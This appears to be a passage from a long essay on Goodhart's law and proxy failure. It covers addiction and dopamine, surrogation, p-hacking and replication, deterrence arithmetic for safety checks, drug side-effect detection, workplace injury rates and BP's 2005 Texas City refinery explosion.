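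The categories also overlap, because the first three describe how the relationship between measure and goal fails, while the adversarial category describes who is involved. The Hanoi rat farmers produced tails without reducing the number of rats, which is a causal failure. The recruitment agency made a regressional failure worse by supplying applicants with large errors.

In a reply to the post, Manheim concedes that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He adds that failures with several agents are all versions of failures that can happen with one, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. A good defence of the scheme, then, may be to treat "adversarial" as an additional label for any of the other three categories. The label is still useful because it helps predict which remedies will last. A farmer who learns not to push the barometer's needle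 has solved the problem for good, but if a school starts checking for blocks of identical answers, cheats may soon learn to scatter them.

The post's other main objection is that regressional effects aren't what Goodhart's law is about. If seven-foot players are better on average than shorter ones, height is an imperfect guide to skill. But it was just as imperfect before anyone selected on it, so the correlation hasn't collapsed. The post suggests reserving the name for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation already implies.

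This is historically accurate, since Goodhart was thinking of attempts at control. Manheim and Garrabrant could answer that the correlation weakens among the top scorers. The post already addresses this objection and sets it aside, which is reasonable enough because that weakening is often harmless.

Heavy-tailed errors provide a better answer, because they can make selecting for very high scores useless even when nobody reacts to the measure. The measure then stops working at the top of the range, for the same reason that an ordinary high score overstates ability. A scheme that left out regressional effects would exclude this failure along with the harmless cases.

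## Examples from psychology: reward signals, adopted targets and p-values

A proxy can fail without deliberate cheating like that of the teachers who changed answer sheets and the villagers who farmed rats. It can fail inside one person's brain, and among managers and scientists who sincerely want to reach the goal.

### Addiction and the brain's measure of value

The brain cannot work out in advance how much every possible action will help a person live well. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that it relies on a proxy, the chemical messenger dopamine. In their account, the goal is the person's fitness or wellbeing, and the regulator is the brain circuit that prioritises some actions over others. The agents are the brain's representations of those actions, such as having lunch or phoning a friend. These representations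 compete for attention, time and energy.

Normally, a burst of dopamine follows something unexpectedly good and strengthens whatever action led to it. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so they strengthen drug-taking whether or not it does the person any good. With repeated use, the brain becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and other activities seem less worthwhile. This is a proxy failure without gaming, because a signal in the brain can't plan or deceive.

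Using a drug to trigger the reward signal is mainly a causal failure, like pushing a barometer's needle to change the weather. Large doses also cause an extremal failure because they drive the signal far beyond its usual range.

The mistake also fails to correct itself, and one explanation comes from the theory of reward prediction errors, meaning differences between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the theory's success to recordings from monkeys in the 1990s. Most of the dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward, fired as usual after a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. In its simplest form, learning from these errors follows the rule

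new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose a meal is worth 10, the first estimate of its value is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The estimate rises to 1 after the first meal, 6.5 after ten and 9.95 after fifty, when the error is so small that learning has almost stopped. But a drug that acts directly on dopamine can keep producing an error no matter how fully the user expects its effect. If every dose produces an error of 2, each adds 0.2 to the drug's estimated value, even if the drug is worth nothing. Starting from 0, that estimate reaches 10 after fifty doses and 20 after a hundred.

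This is a simplified version of a model by the neuroscientist David Redish. In a real brain the response must level off somewhere. *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addictions, raises a more serious problem. The model seems to imply that only drugs can cause addiction, yet people also become addicted to gambling.

Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, tested the idea in mice. The mice learned to press one lever for a drop of fat solution and another for a brief artificial stimulation of their dopamine neurons. As they learned, their dopamine response to the fat moved to the cue that announced it and disappeared at delivery. The stimulation also produced a response to its cue, but the response at delivery persisted, as the model requires. It also persisted with cocaine.

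When 68 of the mice had to choose, 40 per cent preferred the fat, 19 per cent preferred the stimulation and the rest had no clear preference. Their choices correlated with their dopamine response to the two cues but not with the response at delivery. The researchers then made the stimulation 15 times longer for 27 of the mice. About half switched to it, a quarter had preferred it all along, and the remaining 22 per cent still chose the fat. So raising the proxy directly can outweigh a natural reward, but how often it does depends on the animal and how much stimulation it gets.

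The human evidence is weaker, especially for opioids. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, discuss two brain-scan studies of people with long histories of heroin dependence. In one, injected heroin produced a high but no measurable rise in dopamine. Robinson and Berridge reply that methadone, a substitute opioid the participants had taken only a day earlier, may have masked the effect. They add that the scans are insensitive, so the 8 to 9 per cent change that another team found with morphine may reflect roughly a fivefold rise in dopamine. These points are fair, but Robinson and Berridge concede that nobody has shown that heroin itself raises dopamine in humans.

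Robinson and Berridge also distinguish wanting a drug from liking it. In their theory, dopamine drives the wanting, which can keep growing while the liking stays the same or fades. If they are right, an addict's dopamine is a poor guide even to enjoyment, let alone wellbeing.

Calling dopamine a "proxy for value" may also be too simple. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, different dopamine neurons respond to different things, and dopamine contributes to learning even without reward. This complicates the account by John and colleagues, who define a proxy as a single quantity, but doesn't refute it. A drug that raises dopamine can still cause the brain to misjudge value, even if dopamine also carries other information.

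The journal published twenty commentaries alongside the article. In one of them, *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, Sacco (2024) accepts this account of the brain and criticises economists who regard the sale of extremely addictive products as a legitimate response to what people want. In his view they have the biology wrong, because they assume that people maximise pleasure or some similar quantity. He argues that dopamine signals prediction errors rather than pleasure, and that the body balances many needs at once, often preparing for them before they arise.

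A harder problem is deciding what the goal is. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that an addict's drug-taking reflects the addict's own preferences, and if so, no proxy has failed. In another of the commentaries, the psychiatrist George Ainslie suggests avoiding this problem by calling a reward addictive only if people prefer it temporarily. This can happen when people overvalue rewards that are close. Suppose they divide a reward's value by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and that getting drunk at a party has a value of 50 and feeling well three days after it has a value of 100. Five days before the party, they value getting drunk at 8.3 and feeling well at 11.1, so they prefer feeling well. At the party, the values are 50 and 25, so they drink.

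For Ainslie, a person's goal is what they still want after such temporary preferences pass. This fits the many addicts who repeatedly try to stop. It fits less well with an addict who never wants to stop, and Ainslie accepts that only some eventual harm to evolutionary fitness would then distinguish the addiction from an ordinary goal.

Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that whether a proxy has failed depends on how broadly one views the system. For example, sweetness normally indicates energy-rich food, but aspartame tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar and provides very little energy. This is a failure for a mechanism that evolved to find calories, but someone trying to lose weight buys aspartame because it provides sweetness with so few calories.

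### Surrogation and value capture

People with addictions often know that the drug isn't doing them any good, but in surrogation, people lose sight of the difference between the measure and the goal. Accounting researchers use the term for managers who act as though a measure of a company's strategy were the strategy itself.

Surrogation differs from gaming in that people sincerely believe that improving the measure serves the goal. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo were gaming a measure when, under pressure to sell more products to each customer, they opened accounts that customers didn't know about. They can hardly have thought that this served the customers. An example of surrogation would be a shop manager who wants satisfied customers, tracks their satisfaction with a survey, and starts giving a voucher to anyone who awards top marks. The manager sees the score rise and sincerely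 concludes that customers are happier.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects this tendency. They based people's pay on either one measure of a strategic aim or several measures of the same aim. As they had predicted, people paid on several measures were less inclined to treat the measures as the strategy. In a follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same researchers varied whether people had helped select the strategy, and found that those who had were less likely to surrogate.

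A plausible reason for the first result is that measures sometimes disagree. If the survey score rises while complaints also rise and fewer customers return, the shop manager will find it hard to keep equating the score with satisfaction. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, the employee always understands the difference between measure and goal, and extra measures help because they let an employer reward more of the work. The experiments suggest that extra measures may also help people who have stopped noticing that difference, but they don't show how long this benefit would last in a real company, where managers see the same figures every month for years.

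Surrogation doesn't fit neatly into any one of the four forms. The shop manager's voucher is a causal failure because it raises the score without improving the service. If the manager knew this and used the voucher to earn a bonus, it would be an adversarial failure. A reminder of what the score is for might be enough to correct a sincere manager, but it wouldn't stop one who was after the bonus.

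The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, which he calls value capture. The Inexact Sciences' essay *Surrogation* compares value capture with surrogation and sets out Nguyen's four steps. People start with rich and subtle values, then encounter a simplified version of them, often a number. The simplified version takes over their reasoning and motivation, and their lives get worse. For instance, someone might start walking for their health and buy a step counter. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* uses step counts to illustrate surrogation, since a person who judges their health by steps alone can neglect their diet, posture and mental health.

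One way to tell the two apart is to point out that the number no longer tracks the goal. If the extra miles are damaging a walker's knees, someone who has merely confused steps with health should be grateful to find out, while someone whose values have been captured will want the steps anyway. Nguyen thinks numbers are attractive partly for the same reason games are, because they make clear what counts as success. He worries that citation counts can capture academics' values in this way.

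Value capture is hard to express in the formula M = G + ξ because the goal changes. Once someone wants steps for their own sake, the step count measures their new goal perfectly. The change looks like a failure only when judged by what they used to want or by what is good for them. Nguyen's definition includes such a judgement, since it requires that the person's life get worse. This makes value capture harder to test than surrogation, because a researcher would have to measure both a change in someone's values and a decline in their life.

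### How 0.05 became a target

The same confusion can affect a whole field of research. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. In 1925 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested 0.05, or one in twenty, as a convenient limit for judging whether a result was significant. Psychology journals came to treat a p-value below 0.05 almost as a requirement for publication. Theodore Sterling found in 1959 that 97 per cent of the articles that used significance tests in four psychology journals reported a significant result.

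The goal is to discover real effects, and the proxy is a p-value below 0.05. Researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, so they have a strong reason to reach the threshold. P-hacking lets them reach it without inventing any data, and is more likely to succeed the more analyses they try.

If there is no real effect, each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of producing a significant result anyway. The chance that at least one of k independent analyses does so is

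1 − 0.95^k

When there is no real effect, the chance that at least one of several independent analyses gives a p-value below 0.05 is 23 per cent for five analyses, 40 per cent for ten and 64 per cent for twenty. In practice a researcher's analyses overlap, because they use much of the same data, so the chance rises more slowly.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations to measure how much ordinary flexibility matters. They generated thousands of random data sets with no real effect, starting with 20 observations per group, and counted how often a researcher could find a significant result.

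| What the researcher can choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four of these | 60.7% |

Researchers can often give a respectable reason for any one of these choices. To show where such choices can lead, Simmons and colleagues played songs to students and reported that listening to the Beatles' *When I'm Sixty-Four* had made them almost a year and a half younger. The data were real and the p-value was 0.04. The team had kept checking the results as they came in, left out a third song, and adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, there was no significant difference.

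Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Honest testing gives 80 true discoveries and 45 false ones, so 36 per cent of the significant results are wrong. If everyone used all four kinds of flexibility, there would be about 546 false discoveries and at most 100 true ones, so at least 84 per cent would be wrong. Few researchers are likely to have gone that far, but the example shows how quickly a p-value loses its meaning when nobody knows how many analyses the researchers ran.

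Choosing the best of several analyses is a regressional failure, like choosing the highest estimate in the optimizer's curse. The pressure to publish makes it adversarial as well, though the researchers may sincerely believe in the analysis they chose. John and colleagues point out that selection alone can produce similar results. If laboratories with loose methods publish more, their students get more jobs and take the same methods with them, even if nobody intends to mislead anyone.

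The largest early check was the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), in which 270 researchers repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36 per cent of the replications did. The effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the originals.

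Some of the other results may still be true, and their authors may not have p-hacked. If a study only just reaches 0.05 and has measured the true effect exactly, a replication with the same number of participants has about a 50 per cent chance of reaching 0.05 too. Critics also objected that some replications differed from the originals in ways that could have affected the results. But if the original effects had been accurate on average, the replications should have found smaller effects about as often as larger ones. Instead, the effects they found were about half the size on average, which suggests that p-hacking, publication of only the significant results, or both had inflated the originals.

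Registered reports remove the incentive to get a significant result. A journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and promises to publish the study whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis received support in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

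Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas or for replications they expect to fail. Replications can't explain most of it, though, since the registered reports that tested new ideas had positive results only half the time. The 96 per cent is also implausibly high. If studies have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, they would get positive results only 80 per cent of the time even if every hypothesis were true.

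More than a decade of reform seems to have helped. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, analysed about 240,000 psychology papers published between 2004 and 2024. P-hacking and weak studies both tend to produce p-values just under the 0.05 threshold. The share of significant p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 fell from 32 to 26 per cent, and samples grew. If studies tested real effects and had an 80 per cent chance of detecting them, about 26 per cent of their significant p-values would also fall in that range.

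This is encouraging, but lower p-values are still only a proxy for reliable findings. Samples may have grown partly because recruiting people online became cheap. If reviewers now distrust results just under 0.05, researchers have a reason to aim for 0.01. A researcher who tries twenty independent analyses will still get at least one result below 0.01 by luck 18 per cent of the time.

Direct evidence that reformed methods produce replicable findings is scarcer. Protzko and colleagues (2023) reported a replication rate of 86 per cent for 16 new findings from four laboratories that used large samples and registered their plans in advance. The journal retracted the paper the following year, partly because the team had not registered the analyses behind its main claim.

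## What keeps a measure tied to its goal, and what physical danger adds

Many proxies work well enough for years. Most people can have an occasional drink without becoming addicted, and most banks with sales targets don't open accounts behind their customers' backs. A theory of why proxies fail should also explain why they often don't. In John and colleagues' theory, two conditions create pressure towards failure, but the proxy drifts from the goal only if nothing counters that pressure.

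### Pressure and constraints

The pressure arises when a regulator rewards or selects agents by a proxy in a system complex enough that many things affect the proxy without affecting the goal equally. In one example, a sales department wants more revenue but judges its staff by how many phone calls they make. Working an extra hour raises both calls and revenue. Staying on the line with a hesitant customer raises only revenue, and hanging up early to fit in another call raises only the number of calls.

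Suppose a six-minute call leads to a sale 10 per cent of the time and a two-minute call 2 per cent of the time. A salesperson who switches to short calls makes 30 calls an hour instead of 10, but sales fall from 1 an hour to 0.6. This happens even if the staff aren't cynical, as long as they try different things and keep doing whatever the department rewards.

John and colleagues suspect that the actions that raise only the proxy often take the least effort, and that more complex systems allow more such actions. They admit that nobody has rigorously tested the second idea. They also note that many writers think the pressure on a proxy grows as agents have more at stake in it, which will matter for the argument about danger.

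One constraint they name is a direct causal link between proxy and goal. Nobody can lift a 100-kilogram barbell without the necessary strength, so the lift is a good test of strength. Biologists call an animal signal with this kind of link an index. But a link can be weaker than it seems. Many female birds and fish prefer redder males, and biologists often consider the colour an honest sign of fitness, partly because the pigments behind it depend on the animal's metabolism. Yet some male fish make a different pigment that may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make the usual pigment look brighter. A causal link protects a measure only if there is no easier way to change it, and often there is one, just as a finger can move a barometer's needle without any change in air pressure.

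Another constraint is selection acting on the regulator. If the call target ruins the department's sales, the company's profits fall, and its managers must change the target or risk bankruptcy. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade, because competition between companies disciplines the managers, who then discipline the department. They contrast it with a probably fictional Soviet factory that dissatisfied customers could not put out of business. When the state rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, it made millions of flimsy, useless ones, and when the state switched to weight, it made a single enormous nail.

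Selection protects only the goals that the regulator's survival depends on, so a company can prosper for decades while polluting a river. Selection can even put a regulator at a disadvantage for improving a measure. When Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, no other university followed, students began ranking Princeton lower, and the university eventually dropped the policy.

Unlike the other constraints, tolerance for noise doesn't keep the proxy close to the goal. The regulator accepts the gap, for instance because a better measure would cost more than the mistakes it prevents. Inflation can be harmless for a similar reason. If every restaurant's rating rises by half a star, diners can still tell which one is best, at least until the best ones reach five stars.

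Finally, if the proxy drifts far enough from the goal, the whole system may collapse, as the rat bounty did in Hanoi. This ends the failure, but it may happen only after most of the damage is done.

This theory is hard to test as it stands, because its defenders can always find a strong enough constraint when a proxy stays close to its goal and call the constraint too weak when the proxy drifts. A fairer test is to name a constraint in advance, for which physical danger is a good candidate, and check whether proxies stay closer to their goals where it is present.

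### Targeting the thing itself

The simplest way to avoid proxy failure is to do without a proxy. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies points out that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and targeting the temperature doesn't make it a worse measure. Likewise, the number of smallpox infections is a very good measure of progress toward eliminating smallpox. Central banks have largely given up intermediate targets such as the money supply and now target inflation itself. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies adds that Goodhart advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets in general.

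A reader of the second post objected that people can count only the smallpox cases that somebody detects or reports. An official could lower the number of detected cases by testing less, or the number of reported cases by threatening anybody who reports them. Davies grants that a direct measure can be inaccurate, but treats inaccuracy as a separate problem from Goodhart's law.

That separation is too neat, because if M is the reported number of cases and G is the true number, then hidden cases are part of the discrepancy ξ, and an official who hides them is gaming the measure. But Davies's distinction is still useful, because a direct measure leaves much less room for gaming. An official rewarded for the number of vaccine doses given can waste doses in many ways. An official rewarded for having few cases has to prevent them or hide them, and smallpox is hard to hide because survivors often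 have scars. Similarly, an office worker can fool a thermostat with a bag of ice, but their colleagues will soon complain about the heat.

Davies's advice for people who have to use indirect measures is much like Manheim's. One reader adds in a comment that whoever is accountable for a figure shouldn't also compile it, which is why a central bank shouldn't produce the inflation statistics.

### The case that danger helps

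If the goal is to keep people alive, a count of deaths is about as direct as a measure can be. This is one reason to expect proxies to stay closer to their goals in dangerous work. Physical danger could also strengthen all four constraints that John and colleagues list, though they don't list danger itself as one.

A garage that does compulsory safety checks on cars might give each mechanic a daily quota. The goal is safe cars, and the proxy is the number of checks completed. A mechanic who falls behind can skip the brake test and tick the box anyway.

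If the brakes then fail, the driver finds out at once, without needing statistics. A wrecked car is hard to fake or explain away. The police can examine the brakes, find the last safety check and see who signed the form. Few people will tolerate a garage that gets its customers killed, so it will lose business and the government may close it. If the mechanic also drives the car, they have a good reason to test the brakes even when nobody is watching. When a school teaches to the test, by contrast, the harm may take ten years to appear, nobody can trace it to a particular lesson, and the teacher doesn't suffer from it.

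Some dangerous things have become much safer. John and colleagues mention workplaces, consumer products and medicines, which once included arsenic sold as a universal cure. They give some of the credit to regulators who kept changing the rules as companies found ways around them. This fits the idea that danger keeps regulators alert, although better technology must also have helped.

### When gaming still pays

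Whether danger deters the mechanic depends on how likely they are to get caught. Suppose, purely for illustration, that skipping the test earns a bonus worth 10, that faking the paperwork costs 2, and that the mechanic loses 100 if somebody detects the harm and traces it to them. If the chance of that is p, the mechanic's expected gain is

10 − 2 − 100p

which is positive only if p is below 8 per cent. If every skipped test led to an immediate crash with an obvious cause, no sensible mechanic would skip one. The table adds three complications, one at a time.

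| What happens after a skipped test | Chance of detection | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate crash with an obvious cause | 100% | −92 |
| Rarity: only one skipped test in five leads to a crash | 20% | −12 |
| Uncertain blame: investigators blame the driver or the weather for half of the crashes | 10% | −2 |
| Delay: in four out of ten of the remaining cases, the crash comes too late for anyone to connect it with the test | 6% | +2 |

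None of these complications alone would make skipping the test worthwhile, but together they do. A mechanic who skips one test a month would still have a 52 per cent chance of getting caught within a year, so the danger may reveal the problem to the regulator even when it doesn't deter the mechanic.

Real crashes are much rarer than this. If one skipped test in a thousand leads to a crash, the chance of detection is at most 0.1 per cent, and the loss would have to be more than 8,000 to deter anyone. Delay also makes the penalty feel smaller. If the mechanic counts a loss next year as half as bad as the same loss today, skipping the test seems worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below 16 per cent.

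Uncertain blame can also weaken the motive to look for harm. Stricker and Psaty (2004), in *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions*, point out that a drug company is legally liable for its product but has no economic interest in finding out that it is unsafe. When a whole class of similar drugs has the same side effect, it isn't always possible to blame one company.

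In the formula, doubling the loss deters the mechanic as much as doubling the chance of detection. Research on crime suggests that real people respond differently. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the consequences. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice, reaches the same conclusion. The research company NSI (2024) interprets the literature as ranking the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

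This is a problem for the argument from danger, because a death makes the punishment more severe but not necessarily quicker or more likely. Engineers and doctors may not respond to penalties as criminals do, but it is risky to assume that fear of a terrible outcome will keep them honest when they are unlikely to get caught.

Random inspections are more reliable. Suppose the brake-testing machine keeps a log, and an inspector compares the log with the paperwork for one car in ten. A skipped test then has at least a 10 per cent chance of being detected even if nobody crashes, so skipping it is no longer worth the risk. Danger still helps, because people are more willing to pay for inspectors when lives are at stake.

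It also helps if the mechanic bears the risk. Suppose the mechanic owns the car and counts a crash as a loss of 100. If one skipped test in five leads to a crash, the mechanic's expected loss from skipping a test is 20, whether or not anybody finds out. If the victim is equally likely to be any one of a thousand people, including the mechanic, that expected loss falls to 0.02. The rat farmers of Hanoi were in much the same position, since they shared the risk of plague with everyone around them.

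Heavy penalties also give people a reason to hide the harm. Suppose that after a crash, the police will certainly identify the mechanic unless the records disappear. Trying to destroy them costs him 30 and works half the time. If the penalty is 100, trying saves him 50 on average, which is more than the 30 it costs. If the penalty is 40, it saves him only 20, so he has no financial reason to try. Danger therefore helps most when people have a stake in the goal itself, as they do when their own lives depend on it. If they have a stake only in the recorded harm, danger can give them more reason to manipulate the measure.

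### Danger and the four forms of failure

Deterrence works only on people who know they are doing something wrong. It can therefore prevent some adversarial failures, but not mistakes made in good faith.

Suppose a town notices that streets with more warning signs have fewer crashes. This is because careful neighbourhoods ask for more signs, but the town concludes that signs prevent crashes and puts up hundreds. Threatening the officials with punishment won't correct this causal error, because they believe they are saving lives. Because crashes are dangerous, the police record the serious ones, so the officials have good data. But they will discover the mistake only if they compare the streets that got new signs with similar streets that didn't.

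Physical danger can make an extremal error more obvious. Suppose a haulage company finds that each extra tonne on its lorries raises profits, so it keeps adding more until a lorry's brakes overheat on a steep hill. The cause is clear without a comparison group, but the failure may have killed someone. The company could have found the limit safely by testing a lorry loaded with sandbags on an empty track. If there is no sharp limit and each extra tonne makes a crash slightly more likely, a single accident won't reveal the problem. The company would have to compare crash rates at different loads.

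Danger doesn't remove regressional error, and can make it harder to avoid. Serious accidents are usually rare, so counts of them are small and depend heavily on luck. Suppose a city has 1,000 equally dangerous junctions that average two crashes a year each. By chance, about 17 will have six or more crashes in a given year. If the city puts warning signs at those 17, crashes there will probably fall by at least two thirds the following year, even if the signs do nothing. People are more likely to act after an alarming year, just when the figures would have improved anyway.

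Choosing the safest option has the same problem. A buyer who picks the ladder model with the fewest deaths last year may have picked one whose low count was only due to luck, however much they care about staying alive.

### How ordinary deaths hide extra ones

Even deaths can go unnoticed if people were already dying of the same thing. In *Learning how to control biases in studies to identify adverse effects*, Jick (2008) recalls four decades of research on drug side effects. He explains that harm is hard to detect when a drug occasionally causes a common illness, such as heart attacks in elderly people, but may be easy to detect when a drug often causes a rare one.

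The background rate of a condition can determine whether anyone notices that a drug causes it. Suppose 10,000 people take each of two drugs, and each drug seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of them, or ten people. The first drug causes heart attacks in elderly patients, 500 of whom would have had one that year anyway. The expected total rises to 510, but chance typically moves it up or down by about 22, so the ten extra cases would be hard to notice. The second drug causes a condition that normally affects 1 person in 100,000, so doctors would see about ten cases among the 10,000 patients when they expected about 0.1.

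If ten million people took the drug, it would cause 10,000 heart attacks. Each would be sudden, visible and impossible to fake, but no doctor could tell which patients would not have had one without the drug. A randomised trial would need roughly 750,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

Thalidomide shows how much easier it is to identify an unusual harm. When women took the drug during pregnancy, it caused phocomelia, a severe malformation of the limbs that is otherwise very rare. Doctors recognised the connection without a formal study, but Jick estimates that about 9,000 babies were born with the condition before they did. Stricker and Psaty think the drug's role should have been easy to recognise, and blame the delay of several years on doctors' inexperience with such problems.

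They add that a side effect can be hard to detect if it looks like the illness the drug is meant to treat. For example, some drugs for irregular heartbeats can cause irregular heartbeats, and a doctor whose patient dies of one will naturally blame the illness.

A distinctive harm can be easier to trace, even after a long delay. Some daughters of women who took the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy developed vaginal cancer years later. According to Stricker and Psaty, researchers needed only eight patients and 40 people for comparison to establish the link, because this cancer is so rare in young women. Jick's team found that taking oestrogen after the menopause raised the risk of cancer of the lining of the womb more than eightfold, but only after four years of use. The team had the pharmacy and hospital records of a health plan with about 300,000 members, so it could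 compare women who took the hormone with women who didn't.

Alert doctors can find many side effects without such records. Stricker and Psaty cite a review of 18 important side effects, 14 of which were discovered through voluntary reports, mostly in medical journals. Of 47 anecdotal reports that four leading journals published in 1963, 35 were clearly correct. This is good evidence that people notice physical harm and try to explain it. But a list of known side effects includes only those that somebody found, so we can't use it to estimate how many ordinary-looking heart attacks a drug caused.

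## Dangerous work outside medicine: injury rates, air safety and war

American companies that judged their safety by counting workplace injuries have made serious mistakes, one of which preceded an explosion that killed 15 people. This happened even though such injuries should be much easier to count than a drug's side effects, which are hard to trace when they look like ordinary illness. An injured worker feels the harm at once and usually knows the cause.

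### How much of an injury rate is luck

In the United States, an injury or illness caused by work is "recordable" if the person loses consciousness or needs medical treatment beyond first aid, time off, lighter duties or a transfer to another job. The total recordable incident rate, or TRIR, is

TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 / hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a rate of 2 means roughly two incidents a year for every 100 employees. Companies use the rate to choose contractors and judge managers. A cut that needs four stitches counts as much as a lost leg, and a falling girder that just misses somebody doesn't count at all.

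*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the rate depends on chance. Suppose a company has 100 employees and a true rate of 1, and every hour of work carries the same small risk. The company will have no recordable incidents in 37 per cent of years, one incident in another 37 per cent, and two or more in the remaining 26 per cent. A bonus for an injury-free year would therefore pay out more than a third of the time, even if nobody had made the work safer.

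Larger companies have the same problem to a lesser degree. In another of their examples, one company has 7 incidents in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and a second has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The first rate is nearly twice the second, but even if the companies were equally safe, the first would compare at least this badly by chance about 13 per cent of the time. Measuring a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way takes about 300 million hours, or a year's work by 150,000 people.

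Hallowell and colleagues also analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They concluded that 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in the rate was random, that past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data, and that the rate was not associated with deaths.

The arithmetic is sound, but the analysis of company records deserves more caution. The paper says the records cover 3.26 trillion hours of work, which would mean nearly 11 million full-time employees at each company, so "trillion" may be a mistake for "billion". Deaths are also so rare that a study could miss a real connection between them and injuries. SHP's *Safety Metrics*, an article in a British safety magazine, cites research on American mining that used a very large data set and found that injury figures did help predict later fatal accidents. The two findings could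 both be right, since luck matters much less across a whole industry than at one company.

### Injuries that nobody reports

Workers can also lower the recorded injury rate by not reporting injuries. Suppose 100 workers will each get $500 if the year ends without a recordable injury. Someone who reports a badly cut hand in December loses $500 and costs their colleagues another $49,500, so they may well bandage it at home and not report it.

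In GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), auditors for the US Congress found little research on whether safety bonuses affect injury reporting, although several experts believed that some kinds do. The auditors estimated that a quarter of American manufacturers had safety incentive programmes in 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Workers from Reporting Injuries?* (2012). Experts told them that workers may not report an injury if it is fairly minor or easy to hide and the reward is fairly large.

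The earlier calculation about the mechanic and the brake test would predict this, because a small cut is much easier to hide than a death. A bonus may distort the figures for minor injuries but leave those for deaths accurate, so a site that reports very few injuries for its number of deaths should arouse suspicion.

Some employers instead reward people for reporting near misses or suggesting improvements (*Rate based safety programs may discourage reporting*, Business Insurance, 2012). This removes the reason to hide an accident, but it may also encourage trivial reports.

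### The refinery with the "best ever" injury rate

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery, then the third largest in the United States, were restarting a unit after maintenance. According to the official inquiry, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling, and a separate alarm failed to go off. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it safely. The liquid turned to vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

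The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the equipment that overflowed.

Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a senior BP executive that its recordable injury rate was the "best ever". In 2003 and 2004 this rate was the only safety measure in the staff bonus scheme, where it counted for 10 per cent and cutting costs counted for 50 per cent. Three major accidents killed three people at the site in 2004, but BP's managers still raised the bonuses. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 might be the best ever. BP executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

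Other figures were getting worse. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after the explosion, reports that escapes of oil, gas or other material from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. At *The BP Texas City Disaster and Worker Safety* (2007), a House Committee on Education and Labor hearing, the chair of the Chemical Safety Board testified that 18 of 19 earlier start-ups of the same unit had shown abnormal levels and pressures. The refinery also completed 95 per cent of its planned work on preventing fires, explosions and leaks in 2002, but only 79 per cent in 2004. The manager responsible said the figure had fallen since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003.

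Injury rates miss this kind of danger because most injuries come from ordinary accidents such as falls. Suppose a plant has 20 recordable injuries a year, and neglect raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. In nine years out of ten there is still no explosion, and the injury rate looks the same. If managers have meanwhile reduced falls by persuading everyone to hold the handrail, the rate improves even though an explosion has become more likely.

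Even after an explosion, injury figures can understate the danger. In 2010 testimony, the U.S. Department of Labor pointed out that refineries contract out much of their most dangerous work, and that contractors' injuries don't show up in the operators' rates. EHS Today's *A Deadly Industry* reports that none of the 15 deaths at Texas City appear in the federal annual count for oil refineries.

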